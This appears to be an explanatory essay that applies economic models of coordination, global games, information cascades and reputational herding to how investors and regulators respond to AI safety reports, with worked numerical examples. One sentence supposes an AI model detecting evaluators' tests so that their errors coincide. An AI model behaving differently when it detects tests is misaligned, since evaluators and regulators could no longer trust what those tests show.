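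The case for publishing also depends on what else the publisher can do. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) let a central bank act on its information as well as announce it, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's original warning. Likewise, a regulator that can restrict a dangerous model directly relies less on announcements to change what happens.

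### A slanted report

All of these models assume that the developer reports honestly, so its report is as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. If the developer instead slants the report in one direction, the same formula gives the effect on readers who take the report at face value.

Suppose the report and each private finding are equally precise, and the developer understates the risk by 10 points. Readers who care only about the truth give the report half the weight, so their average estimate is 5 points too low. If *r* is 0.75, the weight is

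1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%

The average action is then 8 points too low. Because people want to match each other's actions, the same slant has 60% more effect, which gives the developer more reason to slant its report.

A slant also undermines Svensson's reassurance about equally precise evidence. Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Without a report, the expected squared error is 100. The figures with a report are as follows.

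| Report | Readers who want only the truth | Readers who also want to match (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 68 |
| Understates risk by 10 points | 75 | 132 |

An honest report helps both readers who ignore one another and readers who want to match one another. The slanted report still helps readers who ignore one another, but it leaves those who want to match worse off than if they had never seen it. A report starts to harm readers who want to match when its slant exceeds about 7 points, compared with about 14 points for the other group.

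Readers who see through a slant don't escape it entirely. Suppose half of them know that the report understates risk by exactly 10 points, and know that the other half believe it. The believers' actions are 8 points too low. The better-informed readers correct their own estimates of the risk, but they still want to stay near the average action. If their actions are *d* points too low, then

d = 0.75 × (½ × 8 + ½ × d), which gives d = 4.8

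People end up acting as if almost half of the report's slant were true. An outside critic who exposes a misleading system card may therefore change people's beliefs more than their actions until the exposure is as widely known as the card.

### When enough parties have to act

In the models so far, readers choose how strongly to respond to a report, and small changes in the report have small effects. Some outcomes, like the bank run described earlier, depend on whether enough parties take the same step. For example, a ban on an AI model may be effective only if enough governments join it.

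Suppose a developer relies on short-term loans, and let its strength be the share of its lenders it can lose without failing. If the developer fails, a lender who withdrew is better off by 0.5 than one who stayed, and if it survives, worse off by 0.5. If everyone knows that the strength is 0.6, it is stable for everyone to stay or for everyone to withdraw, in each case because they expect the others to do the same.

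Economists found that a little uncertainty can remove one of these outcomes. In a global game, each party has a slightly different private estimate of the developer's strength. Without a public report, a lender whose estimate leaves them exactly undecided has no idea how it ranks among the others, so they regard every share of withdrawals as equally likely. If the developer's strength is on the borderline between failure and survival, the chance that withdrawals exceed it is one minus that strength. The lender is undecided only if this chance is 50%, so the borderline is 0.5. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021) set out this calculation in *Observing Actions in Global Games* and note that the borderline is the same however accurate the private estimates are.

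A public report can bring back the second outcome, because lenders can use it to predict one another. With α as the precision of the report and β as that of private estimates, there is always a single outcome if

α / √β ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51

Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, derives this condition from work by Morris and Shin. His version replaces the report with a belief that everyone starts with. The number 2.51 applies when strength runs from 0 to 1, as it does here.

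In the first case, the report is vague. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.5 (a precision of 4), while the error in private estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25 (a precision of 16). The ratio is 4 divided by the square root of 16, or 1, so there is one outcome. If the reported strength is 0.5, the developer fails if its true strength is below 0.5. If the reported strength is 0.3, it fails below about 0.63. A developer with a true strength of 0.6 would therefore survive a report of 0.5 but fail after a report of 0.3, even though the gap of 0.2 is well within the report's margin of error.

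Now suppose the report is as precise as private estimates, at 16. The ratio is then 16/4, or 4, which is above the limit. If the report gives a strength of 0.5, lenders may stay calm, in which case only developers below 0.03 fail, or they may panic, in which case every developer below 0.97 fails. The developer with a strength of 0.6 could survive or collapse, and neither the report nor the developer's accounts determine which. In this example, a reported strength below about 0.41 or above about 0.59 still leads to only one outcome.

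The risk in this case comes from a precise report, whereas in the beauty contest a vague one caused the problem. More private research helps in both cases. In this case, if the precision of private estimates rises from 16 to 41, the ratio falls back below the limit and the second outcome disappears.

Open disagreement also makes a panic harder to start. Kuhle found that if people are known to hold sufficiently different views about the developer's strength, there is only one outcome, however precise their other information. Some will stay and some will leave almost regardless of what others do, so few undecided people remain to change the outcome. For this to hold with the precise report above, their starting views would need a standard deviation of about 0.31. Long-running public arguments about how dangerous AI is may therefore make investors less likely to rush in one direction.

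Lenders may also watch one another directly, as people do when a queue forms outside a bank. Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that accurate private information about what others are doing can make several outcomes possible again, whereas accurate private information about the developer does not. They mention the non-binding letters of intent that investors sign before a large project. Investors learn little from these letters about whether the project is sound, but can better judge whether enough others will join.

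### When the developer tries to stop a run

A developer facing a run will try to change what lenders believe or how they behave. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a defender who can make attacking more expensive. Its main example is a central bank that raises interest rates to protect its currency. A developer could similarly pay more interest to lenders who stay.

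Such a defensive step is costly. Hopeless developers can't afford it and strong ones don't need it, so lenders who see it can infer that the developer is somewhere in between. They can react to this news in more than one way.

Suppose the defence costs the developer 0.2, in the same units as its strength, and lenders' private estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. If lenders ignore the defence, no developer uses it, and those with strength below 0.5 fail. If lenders treat it as a sign that the developer will survive, only those below 0.2 fail. Developers between 0.2 and about 0.37 pay for the defence and survive. Stronger developers survive without it, though they lose a few lenders.

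Both patterns are stable, and the developer cannot choose between them, because the value of its defence depends on what lenders already expect. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap. Outsiders could similarly take the training pauses of 2026 as a sign of care or as a sign that something had gone wrong.

Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, found that when convincing people requires a more expensive defence, the developers that use it are worse off because they pay more. If outsiders' private information is poor, some stronger developers that do nothing are better off, because outsiders become less suspicious of inaction. If outsiders are well informed, no developer benefits. Lukyanov also warns that a dramatic defence can be a "signal of fear" that encourages the attack it was meant to prevent.

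A defender may instead manipulate the information. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, Edmond (2011) modelled a government that spreads propaganda to look harder to overthrow. News outlets give some weight to the truth and some to the government's preferred message. If the two weights are equal and the message overstates the government's strength by 0.2, the outlets overstate it by 0.1 on average. Citizens know that governments do this but cannot tell how much to discount the news, because governments of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts.

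In Edmond's model, adding news outlets can help the government. With many outlets, each citizen gets a precise estimate, but the estimates cluster around a value that is too high. Making outlets more reliable has the opposite effect, and a given percentage increase in reliability has twice the effect of the same increase in the number of outlets, so the government is more likely to fall if both grow at the same rate.

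The lesson also applies to safety reports, though a developer is not a dictatorship and its readers have more sources. An independent investigation such as METR's makes the available information more reliable, while twenty articles that repeat a system card only add to its quantity. A reader who judges by the number of articles may become much more confident without learning anything new about the model.

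Edmond's model has only one outcome, while Angeletos and colleagues' model has many, because people observe different things in each. In Edmond's model, people see a single stream of news that mixes the truth with the manipulation. In Angeletos and colleagues' model, they see the defender's action separately from their evidence about its strength, so they can all settle on any one of several interpretations of that action. The effect of a developer's costly public gesture is therefore harder to predict than the effect of a quiet change to the wording of its report.

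### Which investors gain by matching others

How far these models apply to investors depends on how long they plan to hold their shares. An investor with a 75% chance of selling before the truth about an AI model comes out cares mostly about what other investors will think at the time of sale, so an *r* of 0.75 is a reasonable approximation. A pension fund planning to hold its shares for 20 years has an *r* closer to zero. A fund manager whose clients compare each year's results with those of rival funds is somewhere in between, even if the money is invested for the long term.

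Investors don't always gain by copying others, because a buyer who arrives after everyone else pays a higher price. Traders want to buy before the crowd, so they try to match the opinion that others will hold when they sell. They therefore pay closer attention to a report that everyone will soon have read, such as a system card published at a launch, than to one that few people will notice.

Some investors, such as index funds, buy at the same time without forming any opinion. Their buying makes the rise in Anthropic's shares on November 30 poor evidence that investors were trying to match one another's reading of Amodei's essay.

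The model of a run fits some investors better than others. When a shareholder sells, another investor buys the shares and the company keeps the money it raised, although a lower share price makes it harder to raise more. Lenders who refuse to renew a loan do take money away, and so do backers who pull out of a funding round that needs a minimum amount. A developer that pays for data centres with short-term debt is therefore more exposed to a run than one that has already sold enough shares to cover its costs.

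Few investors can test whether a model helps people make weapons or conceals its aims, so their private information about these risks is poor. A system card may be vague, but the variance of its error is probably less than eight times that of an ordinary investor's own estimate. By Svensson's test, a more precise card would therefore help investors if it is honest. If the card is slanted, their lack of independent evidence is a greater problem.

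Commercial questions are different. An investor can ask a developer's customers whether they plan to renew their contracts, and may learn more from them than from a general statement that safety concerns could reduce sales. A widely read but vague warning could then draw attention away from better private evidence, which is what worried Morris and Shin. Large customers that test models on their own work also have good private information, and most can act on it because they have little reason to match other customers' choices.

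### When regulators wait for one another

Government restrictions on a model are often strategic complements, meaning that each government gains more from restricting it when others do too. If only one country bans the model, users there may still reach it through a foreign service, and the country also loses investment. As more governments join, the ban becomes harder to avoid and each country's disadvantage shrinks. Unlike traders in a beauty contest, these governments create real value by acting together, so they may be right to rely on a shared report.

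However, a powerful government that hosts a major developer may not need other governments to help it restrict a model. The American order in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which left other countries with nothing to restrict. A country with only users could not have done this alone.

Testing is different, because a government that publishes its results lets the others benefit without paying. Each would then rather leave the work to someone else. Suppose an accurate test is worth 14 to each government, as in the earlier example, and costs 5. If two governments decide independently, each tests with the probability *p* at which it has no preference between testing and waiting:

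14 − 5 = 14 × p, which gives p ≈ 64%

There is then a 13% chance that neither government tests. With ten governments, each is more willing to rely on the others, and the chance that none of them tests rises to 32%. The problem disappears if they agree on who will test. Britain's AI Security Institute already partly plays this role.

Warnings to banks fall between these two cases. American officials could help their banks by warning them about Mythos Preview whether or not Britain did the same, since each bank gains by repairing its own systems. But banks in different countries are connected, so each country is also safer if the others warn their banks too.

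Some regulators have much better private information than others. The British and American testing bodies have had early access to models, while most governments have to rely on published reports. Suppose many governments are considering a joint ban, and each has only a very rough idea of how many must join for it to be effective. Their private estimates have a precision of 1, and a public report has a precision of 4. The ratio of the public precision to the square root of the private precision is then 4, above the limit of 2.51, so a report that leaves the question open could lead to a joint ban or to none, depending on what each government expects the others to do. If the private estimates had a precision of 16, the ratio would be 1 and there would be only one outcome.

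That calculation probably overstates how helpless governments are. The global game has a very large number of players who decide separately, whereas a few governments can negotiate and make their promises conditional on what the others do. They can also agree in advance on a test result that would lead them all to act. A published threshold would give each government a better reason to expect the others to act than a report they had to interpret afterwards.

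## When investors and regulators copy one another

If ten funds sell a developer's shares in the week after it publishes a system card, they may all have read the card and separately reached the same conclusion. Each may instead have sold because it expected the others to, as in the models of matching. Or the later sellers may have assumed that the earlier ones knew something they didn't. Only the last case is strictly herding, which means that people infer information from what others did and follow that instead of their own information.

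In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if learning what others decided makes her reverse her own decision. They call it "spurious herding" when people who face similar choices react alike to the same public news without copying one another, as when interest rates rise and everyone sells shares. The difference matters for judging an AI model by what investors do, because ten investors who each read the system card provide much better evidence than one who read it and nine who copied her.

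### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how rational people can end up ignoring their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a developer, all at the same price. Half of such developers are worth backing. Each investor has done private research that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier investors' decisions but not their findings.

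The first investor follows their own research, so the second can work out what the first one found. If the second investor's research agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two findings cancel out and the second investor chooses at random.

If the developer is worth backing, the chance that both invest is

0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 59.5%

If it is not, the chance is

0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%

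A third investor who sees two investments but has unfavourable research therefore puts the chance that the developer is worth backing at

(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 57%

The third investor invests anyway. The fourth knows that the third would have invested whatever their research showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and invests too. This is an information cascade, and everyone after the second investor joins it. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way.

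The first two decisions therefore start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases the two decisions differ, and the third investor is in the same position as the first. A cascade eventually begins, and about a quarter of cascades are wrong (19.5 out of 79).

Investors in a cascade are right 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% they would achieve alone. If 11 of them had pooled their findings and gone with what most of those findings suggested, they would have been right 92% of the time. The hundredth investor has no better evidence than the third, even though 99 backers look far more impressive than two.

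Cascades depend on coarse choices, such as whether to invest at all. An investor who can put in any amount reveals their confidence by how much they invest. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) states that cascades do not form when people adjust their actions to every small change in their evidence. In Banerjee's model, people have a continuous range of options but gain only by choosing exactly the right one, so they do better to copy someone else's choice exactly than to choose something close to it.

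There is some evidence that experts copy too. The same survey cites a field experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own evidence.

### An early report and a late test

A public report can start a cascade before anyone has decided. Suppose the developer publishes a favourable system card, and such cards are right 71% of the time. An investor whose own research is unfavourable still puts the chance that the developer is worth backing at 51%, and invests. Every other investor does the same whatever their research shows, so nobody's research influences any decision.

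If the card were right only 69% of the time, the first investor would trust their own research whenever it disagreed with the card. Later investors could then learn from that decision. The table shows how often investors who decide late make the right choice.

| Accuracy of the early card | Late investors who choose correctly |
|---|---|
| No card | 75% |
| 69% | 80% |
| 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% |

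Raising the card's accuracy from 69% to 71% lowers late investors' chance of being right by 9 percentage points, although a very accurate card still helps everyone. In Morris and Shin's model, a more accurate report can do harm because readers want to match one another. Here each investor cares only about being right, and the harm occurs because late investors lose the information that early decisions would have revealed.

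An independent test has a more reliable benefit if it is published after a cascade has started, because investors' decisions are already uninformative and the test cannot make them less so. Suppose two investors have backed the developer, a thousand more have followed, and an outside evaluator then publishes an unfavourable result. If such tests are right 70% of the time, the next investor's estimate falls from 75% to 57%. Unfavourable findings from their own research would lower it to 36%, so this investor acts on that research, and later investors can learn from the decision.

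Even a test that was right only 57% of the time would break the cascade, because the thousand investors who copied the first two added no evidence. If the test were right 88% of the time, it would start a cascade in the opposite direction, since it would deter even investors whose own research was favourable.

Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a group of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade when each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time. The figure is 81% without any public evidence, 86% if one piece of public evidence appears on average while they are deciding, and 98% if ten do. For AI, this favours a steady supply of modest outside tests over a single prominent one at launch. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and ten evaluators will make the same mistake if the model can detect all their tests.

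### When the price moves

The investors in these examples all pay the same price, but the price of a listed share changes as investors trade. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the developer is sound and nothing if it is not, and the two are equally likely, so the price starts at $50. When an investor with favourable research buys, the price rises to $70. A second investor would then value the share at $50 and sell if their own research was unfavourable, or value it at $84 and buy if it was favourable. The price already reflects the first investor's evidence, so the second has no reason to copy the purchase.

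Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that price changes prevent herding if traders are uncertain only about how news affects a share's value. Herding can occur if they are also unsure whether there was any important news.

For example, a share is worth $50 if a new system card contains nothing important. If the card matters, the share is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. The dealer who sets the price thinks there is a 20% chance that the card matters. If it does, all the traders know this, but each has only a 70% chance of being right about whether the news is good. If it doesn't, they buy and sell at random.

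Suppose the first two traders buy. The dealer suspects that the purchases weren't based on any information and raises the price only to about $58. A third trader, who knows that the card matters, realises that both buyers had favourable research. Even if the third trader's own research is unfavourable, it cancels out only one of those findings. The trader therefore values the share at $70, more than the dealer's price, and follows the crowd by buying despite their own evidence.

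Avery and Zemsky add that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to purchases made during it. Their third source of uncertainty is the quality of traders' information. A dealer who overestimates how much buyers know may then mistake imitation for new information and set the price too high.

Copying also requires investors to see one another's trades in time. Bikhchandani and Sharma think this is unlikely for individual shares but more plausible for groups of shares, such as those of one industry. Not everyone can join a buying herd, because every buyer needs a seller. For both reasons, the fall in chip shares in September 2026 is a more plausible place to look for herding than the reaction to a single system card, although investors had also heard the same public warnings about chip shares and may have sold without copying one another.

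### Private funding rounds

A private funding round is closer to the original cascade model. Investors in the same round usually pay the same price and often know who is leading it.

Suppose the lead investor has seen the developer's internal documents and is right 75% of the time, while the others are right 70% of the time. If the lead invests, an investor whose own research is unfavourable still sees a 56% chance that the developer is worth backing, so everyone follows the lead and twenty backers reflect only one investor's judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone with this influence a fashion leader. They show that later investors would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second investor would then use its own research.

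A regulator or customer should not treat a long list of backers as evidence of safety. The lead investor may have studied the developer's revenue much more closely than its tests for biological weapons risk, and investors who copied its decision can't fill that gap.

Some features of real funding rounds weaken the argument. Investors can invest less when they have doubts, and the price can change from one round to the next. Investors can also ask the lead investor for its reasons, though a lead that wants the round to succeed has an incentive to sound confident.

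If the developer needs a minimum amount of money, investors may also join a round because they expect others to. According to *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019), when people can see one another's choices accurately, this helps them coordinate more than it tells them about the developer's strength. A rush to join therefore does not prove that investors are learning about the developer from the lead investor.

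### Being wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that fund managers who care about their reputations may imitate one another and ignore substantial private information. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarises the mechanism as sharing the blame. Able managers see related evidence, so they tend to be right or wrong together, while poor managers make unrelated mistakes. A manager who is wrong along with others therefore looks more able than one who is wrong alone.

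Suppose two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Half of managers are able, and the able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time. The other half guess. An employer who believes that both managers followed their own evidence will judge the second manager as follows.

| Second manager's decision | Chance of being able if the decision was right | Chance of being able if it was wrong |
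|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 64% | 53% |
| Different from the first manager's | 47% | 20% |

Managers look more able when they are wrong along with others than when they are right alone. A manager who decides second therefore ignores their own evidence and copies the first.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that reputational herding required able managers to share evidence in this way. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually does not. Suppose an investment has an initial 55% chance of success and the managers' evidence is independent. The first manager invests. If the second manager has unfavourable evidence, it only cancels out the first manager's favourable evidence, and the chance of success returns to 55%. Success is still more likely than failure, so a second manager who wants to turn out right also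 invests.

Concern for reputation can also reduce copying. Suppose a successful investment would earn more than a failed one would lose. Someone investing their own money would then invest even when success and failure were equally likely, and might follow the first investor even if their own research was unfavourable. A manager who cares only about being right lacks this financial reason to invest. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that concern for reputation may therefore improve the information available to later investors.

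Officials also have careers to protect. An official who restricts a model alone and turns out to be wrong will look like an alarmist, while one who leaves it on sale after several other countries have restricted it will have little excuse if someone then uses it in an attack. Reputational herding could keep every government waiting for a long time and then lead many of them to act within a few weeks. It would be strongest where the public judges officials against their foreign counterparts.

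### How policies spread

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that countries sometimes adopt laws in an information cascade, copying others despite their own information. This may explain how laws spread, but similar laws alone do not show that legislators ignored their own evidence.

Research on courts offers a more detailed comparison. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled appeal courts of equal rank that decide similar cases in turn. In their model, the courts often settle on the wrong answer, and the mistake can last because the Supreme Court rarely reviews a question on which lower courts agree. Eric Talley objected that such cascades require very restrictive conditions, partly because judges explain their decisions in writing, so a later judge can assess the reasons as well as the ruling.

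The same distinction applies to AI regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute published Mythos Preview's success rates, the number of attempts and the limits of the simulations, so another government could judge how far the results applied to its own banks. A government that copied the American order of June 2026 would have had much less public evidence about the danger, and would have relied more on the assumption that American officials knew more than they had published.

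American state laws show why copying is hard to identify. New York's law resembles California's earlier SB 53, including in its maximum penalty for a first violation. New York's legislators may have treated California's decision as evidence of what works, or they may have matched its law because developers already followed those rules. Legislators in both states may also have responded to the same dangers and lobbying. Illinois requires the annual audits that California had dropped, so its legislators did not follow California on that point.

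Governments can reduce copying by recording their judgements before they see anyone else's. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, junior judges voted before senior ones so that they would not defer to their elders. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that US Navy courts use a similar order today. A group of countries that assessed a model together could ask Britain to speak last, or keep all verdicts sealed until every country had reached one. Either method would preserve more independent evidence, but the delay could cause harm if the model was already in use.

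### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Investors or regulators who act alike may be responding to the same report, trying to match one another, or learning from one another's decisions. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | Same report | Wish to match | Learning from others' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | People act soon after the report, whoever goes first | People may act together if they expect one another to | Later people follow earlier ones, especially the well informed |
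| New independent evidence | Each person changes their mind as far as the evidence justifies | People may wait until they expect others to respond | A modest public test can change many decisions |
| Reversals | They follow changes in the facts | They become harder as more people join | A long run is as easy to reverse as a short one |

The best evidence of copying would include what each person believed before learning what the others had done. Without that, it helps to know the order in which people decided. A study of kidney transplants, described in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, recorded this order. Patients in a queue were offered each kidney in turn, and they were more likely to refuse one that others had already turned down. They inferred that it was of poor quality, and usable kidneys went to waste despite a severe shortage.

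A group can reverse its choice even when the facts have not changed. In an example from the same survey, after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the right choice switches. That possibility alone makes the next person rely on their own evidence again, and the group switches more than 9% of the time. AI developers update their models often, and each update gives investors and regulators a similar reason to reconsider, even if the risk has not changed.

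Reputational herding needs a further test, because a manager who copies others to avoid blame can look like one who copies to learn. A researcher could compare decisions that employers can see with confidential ones. A manager who wants information should copy either way, while one who fears blame has less reason to copy in private. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on holdings and prices can separate these motives, even after researchers account for public news.

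### Anthropic's share sale

A cascade was possible in the offering stage of Anthropic's November 2026 share sale because every buyer paid the same price. If large funds ordered early, others who heard about it could have followed regardless of their own research, which would help explain why orders far exceeded the shares on offer.

The public record does not show which investors ordered first or what they knew about other orders. The order total also exaggerates demand if investors asked for more than they wanted because they expected to receive only part of their order. The company had raised the price above its planned range, so strong demand had already made the shares less of a bargain.

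Before the sale, prospective buyers cut their valuations after Anthropic's briefing on its finances and a fall in the Nasdaq. The timing is consistent with the buyers reacting to the same news.

After trading began, the shares fell below the offer price within a week and then recovered sharply. Such reversals can happen when a cascade breaks, but also when a price starts too high or when index funds have to buy. The simple cascade model assumes a fixed price, so it no longer applied once the price could move. The available evidence is therefore compatible with copying but gives no particular reason to believe it happened. The banks that ran the sale could learn more by comparing when each investor ordered with what that investor had been willing to pay before hearing about demand.

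### The warnings to banks

The American and British responses to Mythos Preview are a better-documented case. American officials warned their banks on April 7, 2026, and the British authorities issued their joint statement on May 15. This order fits with British officials having followed American ones.

The British authorities also had independent evidence from the AI Security Institute's tests, which makes a cascade less likely. Officials in both countries had heard from Anthropic, so they could have reached similar conclusions without paying attention to one another. A wish to match one another is a weaker explanation, since each country's banks gain from repairing their systems whatever other countries do.

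The joint statement went further than the institute's own findings, so American influence is possible. But British officials may instead have relied on Anthropic's account or on evidence about other models, or feared being blamed if they stayed silent and attackers then broke into a British bank.

Neither country withdrew its warning, but no strong contrary evidence appeared, so it is unclear whether officials would have changed their minds. The June order does not help answer this, because it left other governments with nothing to restrict. British drafts from before April 7 would be more useful evidence. If officials were already preparing a warning, they did not need the American example. If they had decided against one and then changed course without new test results, copying would be the more likely explanation.
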